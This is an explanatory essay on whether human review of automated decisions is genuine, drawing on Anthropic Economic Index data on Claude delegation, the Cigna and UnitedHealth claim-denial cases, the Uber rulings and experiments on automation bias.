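Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, classifies conversations by how the user works with it. A conversation is "automated" if the user hands over a task with little further input, or only passes back feedback until the task is done. It is "augmented" if the user develops the work with Claude, asks it to check something or tries to learn. The table gives the shares of automated and augmented conversations for Claude.ai, the chat service, and for the API, which developers use to build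 Claude into other software.

| Data from | Automated, Claude.ai | Augmented, Claude.ai | Automated, API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First edition | 43% | 57% | |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | still the majority |
| February 2026 | | 53% | sharply lower |

The first row is the least certain because its source, an online summary of *Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), seems to give the first edition's figures under a later title. The 77% comes from Anthropic's September 2025 edition. The January edition (Anthropic, 2026) gives the November shares and the changes used to calculate the August shares. The 53% comes from PPC Land, a trade publication.

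Delegation on Claude.ai rose until August 2025 and then fell back. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as a memory of earlier conversations, contributed to the reversal. The March edition by Anthropic (2026) also found that coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, which Claude Code uses. This shift could lower the delegation rate on Claude.ai even if nobody became less willing to delegate. For example, if half of 100 chats are about coding and users delegate 60% of those but only 40% of the rest, the overall rate is 50%. If half the coding chats then move to Claude Code, the rate for the remaining 75 chats falls to about 47%.

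The fall in the API figure is just as hard to interpret. A growing part of the sample came from Claude Code, which splits a job into many small calls that the index labels separately. The mix of calls may have changed more than the way businesses use Claude.

The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) used a different sampling method and compared products. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session for the same purpose contained one human prompt. So people may delegate more as they switch from chat to Claude Code, even if the figures for each product stay flat.

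None of these categories corresponds to a fully automated decision. A translation request counts as automated even if the user checks every line, and an hour-long discussion of a letter with Claude counts as augmented even if the user sends the final version unread. This also helps explain why long-standing users give fewer one-off instructions on Claude.ai while experienced Claude Code users approve fewer steps. The same person could let an agent run for 20 minutes and then ask for three rounds of changes.

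Anthropic's records cover only Claude, but its February study cites three other studies. An analysis of usage data from Perplexity, another AI company, found that people mostly used the service for productivity and learning. A survey of practitioners found that agents in actual use tended to be simple and supervised by people. The third study found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents. That fits the pattern in Claude Code, but it could reflect either better instructions or less careful reading.

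### From computer code to loans and claims

These records provide little evidence of how many loans, claims or job applications go without human review. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample, while finance and customer service each made up no more than a few percent. The records also count actions or conversations rather than decisions, and one decision about a person may involve dozens of actions.

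Habits from programming may not carry over to such decisions either, because a loan refusal can't be tested the way a programmer tests code, by running it. Anthropic expects trust to develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

Anthropic argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action, because it thinks people's ability to step in when necessary is more important. That position is reasonable for code that someone will test before using. In lending, it would allow the arrangement described in the first section, where officers could stop any refusal before five o'clock but opened no files on busy days.

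Language models may also change how people review the cases they still decide. A loan officer might ask a model to summarize an applicant's payslips and bank statements, and read only the summary. If the summary includes a drop in income but omits the parental leave that explains it, the officer will probably refuse the loan, and the bank will record that a person made the decision.

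## How much of the recorded human review is real?

Nobody has measured what share of recorded reviews are nominal across a whole industry. The evidence comes from a few well-documented companies and a larger number of experiments. At the American health insurer Cigna, doctors signed more than 300,000 denials in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. But child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania noticed when a program's risk scores were wrong, so not every recorded review is nominal.

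### How to recognize nominal review

| What to measure | Suggests nominal review | Why it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per case | too short to read the file | some facts take seconds to check, and an open file may sit unread |
| Overrule rate | close to zero | accurate software leaves little to correct |
| Evidence on the screen | only a score or a proposed outcome | a reviewer may have the file and not open it |
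| Cost of overruling | extra forms, missed targets, discipline | some people overrule the software anyway |

Time is most useful for ruling review out, because nobody can study a medical record in two seconds.

The overrule rate is the easiest of these to find in an organization's records but the hardest to interpret. Suppose reviewers at each of two insurers check 1,000 denials that software proposed.

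| | Accurate software, careful reviewers | Poor software, careless reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong proposals | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong proposals that reviewers overrule | 20 | 20 |
| Overrule rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong denials sent to patients | 0 | 180 |

If reviewers never overrule a correct proposal, the overrule rate is e × c, where e is the share of proposals that are wrong and c is the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch. We can't work out e or c from the overrule rate alone. An insurer can estimate c by planting errors among the proposals. If reviewers catch 15 of 50, c is about 30%, and an overrule rate of 2% implies that nearly 7% of the software's proposals are wrong. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

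Accurate software can also make reviewers worse at catching its mistakes. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), people looked for a tool in pictures of cluttered objects. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A loan officer who sees one bad recommendation a month may likewise miss it because it is rare, even if she checks each one carefully.

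### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness. If the claim doesn't match, the software proposes a denial, and a company doctor signs it. Former employees told ProPublica, which published its investigation in 2023, that doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. According to an internal spreadsheet, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022.

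Reviewing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 75 doctors over the two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and rejected the claim that PxDx lets doctors deny claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and that, because the reviews take place after treatment, no one loses care. It didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. In its formal reply to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", which is a separate question from whether doctors read the files.

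In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. It expected that adding the test to its PxDx list would let it deny about 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. The new denials could therefore save money only if doctors spent almost no time reviewing them.

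The same change would have lowered the share of decisions that Cigna recorded as automated, even though nobody was reading more files. Thousands of claims a year went from being paid automatically to being denied with a doctor's signature.

Reviewers who check carefully can also put their jobs at risk. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, who worked for Cigna for nearly 15 years. She kept finding mistakes in files that nurses had prepared, including one that listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby. Day says her managers put her on a performance plan and warned her in 2020 that she might lose her job if she didn't work faster. Cigna says its doctors may not simply rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. Her cases mostly involved nurses' work rather than software,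 but a speed target discourages reviewers from overruling either.

No court has yet decided whether the reviews by Cigna's doctors were real. Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and in 2025 the judge let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty go forward, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He agreed with Cigna that three of the plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). The schedule both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) gives Cigna until 11 January 2027 to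 respond, and the trial date is 30 November 2027.

### UnitedHealth's predicted discharge dates

UnitedHealth, another American insurer, owns naviHealth, which manages care after a hospital stay. NaviHealth's tool nH Predict compares a patient with past patients to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility. Patients and families sued in November 2023, alleging that the tool had replaced doctors' judgment in denying further care.

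UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a very different process. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, who decide each case individually and without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan a patient's discharge and to help choose when to check whether she still needs to stay.

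Even on this account, the tool can affect who loses coverage. Suppose nH Predict estimates 14 days for a woman with a broken hip, and the coordinator therefore schedules a check for day 14 instead of day 20. The doctor may then read the whole file and reach an honest decision, but the software has caused the patient's coverage to be reviewed six days earlier.

The coordinators may also have had a reason to agree with the tool. The health news site STAT reported that internal documents showed a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry. The target presumably applied to an average, because 1% of a 20-day stay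 is less than five hours. An average would leave room to extend one patient's stay only if other patients left early.

A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care requests rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, as Healthcare Dive reports. The insurers whose documents the investigators read said that predictive tools did not have final authority over these denials, according to *Letter from Ranking Member Blumenthal to UHC* (Blumenthal, 2025). The rise doesn't show whether the tools made the final decisions, because naviHealth took over with its own staff and procedures in the same period. But the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also reported that a UnitedHealthcare committee approved an "auto authorization model" after learning that it led to faster reviews and more denials.

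News stories often say nH Predict has a "90% error rate". That figure comes from the lawsuit and is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the rate can't be applied to all denials.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), provides better figures. It examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials, or about 17% of all denials. For naviHealth's denials, the reversal rate on appeal was 97%.

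These figures don't show how nH Predict performed, because UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the tool for admission requests in May 2023. But UnitedHealth also says a doctor reviewed every naviHealth denial. Although some reversals may have followed new medical records, a 97% reversal rate suggests that many of those reviews, whether real or nominal, gave patients little protection.

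The court hasn't ruled on how UnitedHealth used the tool. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to produce documents about the tool's design, the evaluation and pay of coordinators, and its internal AI Review Board (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). Those documents could show whether staff were penalised for disagreeing with the software. In August, the parties were still disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence, according to the plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave to Amend Pleading* (2026).

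### A symbolic act in Kraków

The ride-hailing company Uber closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. When the drivers sued, Uber said that employees at its Kraków office had investigated before the accounts were closed. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the employees' involvement was little more than a symbolic act. The drivers had had no chance to give their side, and Uber hadn't shown what the employees knew or were qualified to judge.

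Uber replied that people had meaningfully reviewed the cases, and that the ruling concerned only a few drivers in specific circumstances. Later in 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to pay €584,000 because it still hadn't given two drivers the explanation they were due.

The Ola case was more about scores than dismissals. The judges ordered Ola to explain how it used "fraud probability scores" and profiles of drivers' earnings in automated decisions about work and pay. They didn't accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold all of this information.

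A statistician working from Uber's records would have counted the closures as human decisions, as the lower court did. The appeal judges examined what the employees had actually done, which is the legal test of meaningful involvement, and reached the opposite conclusion. The rulings covered only a handful of drivers, so they don't show how often human review is nominal, even at Uber.

### Experiments on following and correcting software

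Researchers can test human review by planting errors that a company would not admit to. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI recommendations. For each job, participants chose three applicants from a pool of five: two white men, two equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and one unqualified applicant. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose white and non-white applicants equally often. When the AI's recommendations were strongly biased towards one group, participants favoured that group's applicants up to 90% of the time.

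The participants were not recruiters and had no job at stake, but experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. *The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes a similar experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. They were as likely to follow discriminatory recommendations on hiring and lending as fair ones.

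Training isn't a reliable remedy either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave written cases and advice from a language model to 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Doctors who received some deliberately wrong advice scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors.

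Results from Dutch experiments are less discouraging. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. Participants in one experiment were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, but 1,345 civil servants tested soon after the childcare benefits scandal were not. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

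The best evidence that people can correct software comes from real cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there answer calls about possible child neglect and decide whether to investigate, and a program shows them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time a technical fault produced wrong scores, which let De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compare the scores staff saw with the correct ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, while a Cigna doctor signing a batch of denials saw neither the patient nor the file.

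Staff in the same county also reduced the racial gap in investigations. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) estimated that the program alone would have selected Black children for investigation at a rate 20 percentage points higher than for white children. With the staff's decisions, the gap was 9 points. The 20-point figure comes from a simulation, because the county never let the program decide alone.

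*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that when judges in one American bail system overruled an algorithm's recommendations, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information it lacked. All of these judges were really reviewing cases, so genuine human review can still make decisions worse.

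*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments and finds that, across many tasks, people and AI together tend to do worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, presumably because they could tell when to ignore it.

We can't use these experiments to estimate what share of reviews at banks or insurers are nominal, because someone who follows 90% of biased recommendations may still have read every résumé. But the experiments do show that a reviewer's name in the record, or even an honest effort, is weak evidence that the reviewer would have caught a mistake.

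### Should the law rely on reviewers at all?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks that policies requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 of them. They assume that officials can recognize an algorithm's bad recommendations, but the evidence suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably. The policies therefore give the public a false sense of security. They also let an agency adopt a flawed system without having to defend it, and shift the blame for errors to the front-line employee who approved the output.

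Suppose a benefits office buys software that wrongly rejects one in five eligible families. If a rule requires a caseworker to confirm each rejection, the office can blame her for the errors instead of having to explain why it uses such software. If she catches a tenth of the errors, 18% of eligible families still lose their benefit.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and then to show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. Under Green's proposal, the public could examine that evidence before the agency goes ahead.

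Other researchers reply that organizations can change the conditions under which reviewers fail. Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that effective overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over their attention and the right intentions. The Allegheny staff had the first two. An insurer could provide the same by showing doctors the file before the recommendation, dropping speed targets and protecting doctors who disagree.

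Some experimental evidence supports this. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting AI advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first. Among the 199 participants, those who used these designs followed wrong advice less often than those who only saw an explanation with it. But participants liked these designs least, so an employer that wants quick decisions and satisfied staff may not choose them.

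The two positions overlap, because Green would accept oversight that passes a test. His objection is convincing against rules that only require a person to sign. The reply is convincing about what reviewers can do, but less so about what organizations will pay for. If Cigna's doctors had spent several minutes on each nerve-test claim, the company would have lost much of its expected saving. Laws that allow only a person to deny a claim still leave companies with an incentive to keep reviews short.

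### Correcting the recorded share

If F is the recorded automated share and q is the share of recorded reviews that are nominal, the share of decisions without real review is

F + (1 − F)q

Suppose an organization records 40% of its decisions as fully automated and 60% as reviewed by a person. If a quarter of those reviews are nominal, the share of decisions made without real human review is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25, or 55%. If three quarters are nominal, it is 85%. The range is wide because most of the decisions are recorded as reviewed, and nobody has measured how many of those reviews are nominal.

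The error matters even more for the trend, because q can change over time. In the next table, software improves, the number of cases grows, and reviewers read fewer of the files they sign.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded automated share | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Nominal share of reviews | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| True share without review | 55% | 70% | 85% |

The share of cases that a person really reviews fell from 45% to 15% in four years, halving about every 2.5 years. This decline does not appear in the records.

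A recorded increase in the share of decisions made without human review may come only from relabelling nominal reviews as no review, and the true share may even have fallen. If the recorded share rises from 40% to 50%, and between a quarter and three quarters of recorded reviews are nominal in each year, the true share was between 55% and 85% at first and between 62.5% and 87.5% later. It may have risen by as much as 32.5 points or fallen by as much as 22.5.

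An auditor could estimate q by drawing 400 reviewed cases at random and looking up whether the reviewer opened the file, for how long, and what she could see. That would give q to within about five percentage points, and the true share in this example to within about three. The auditor should choose cases that reviewers have already finished, because people read more carefully when they know someone is watching.
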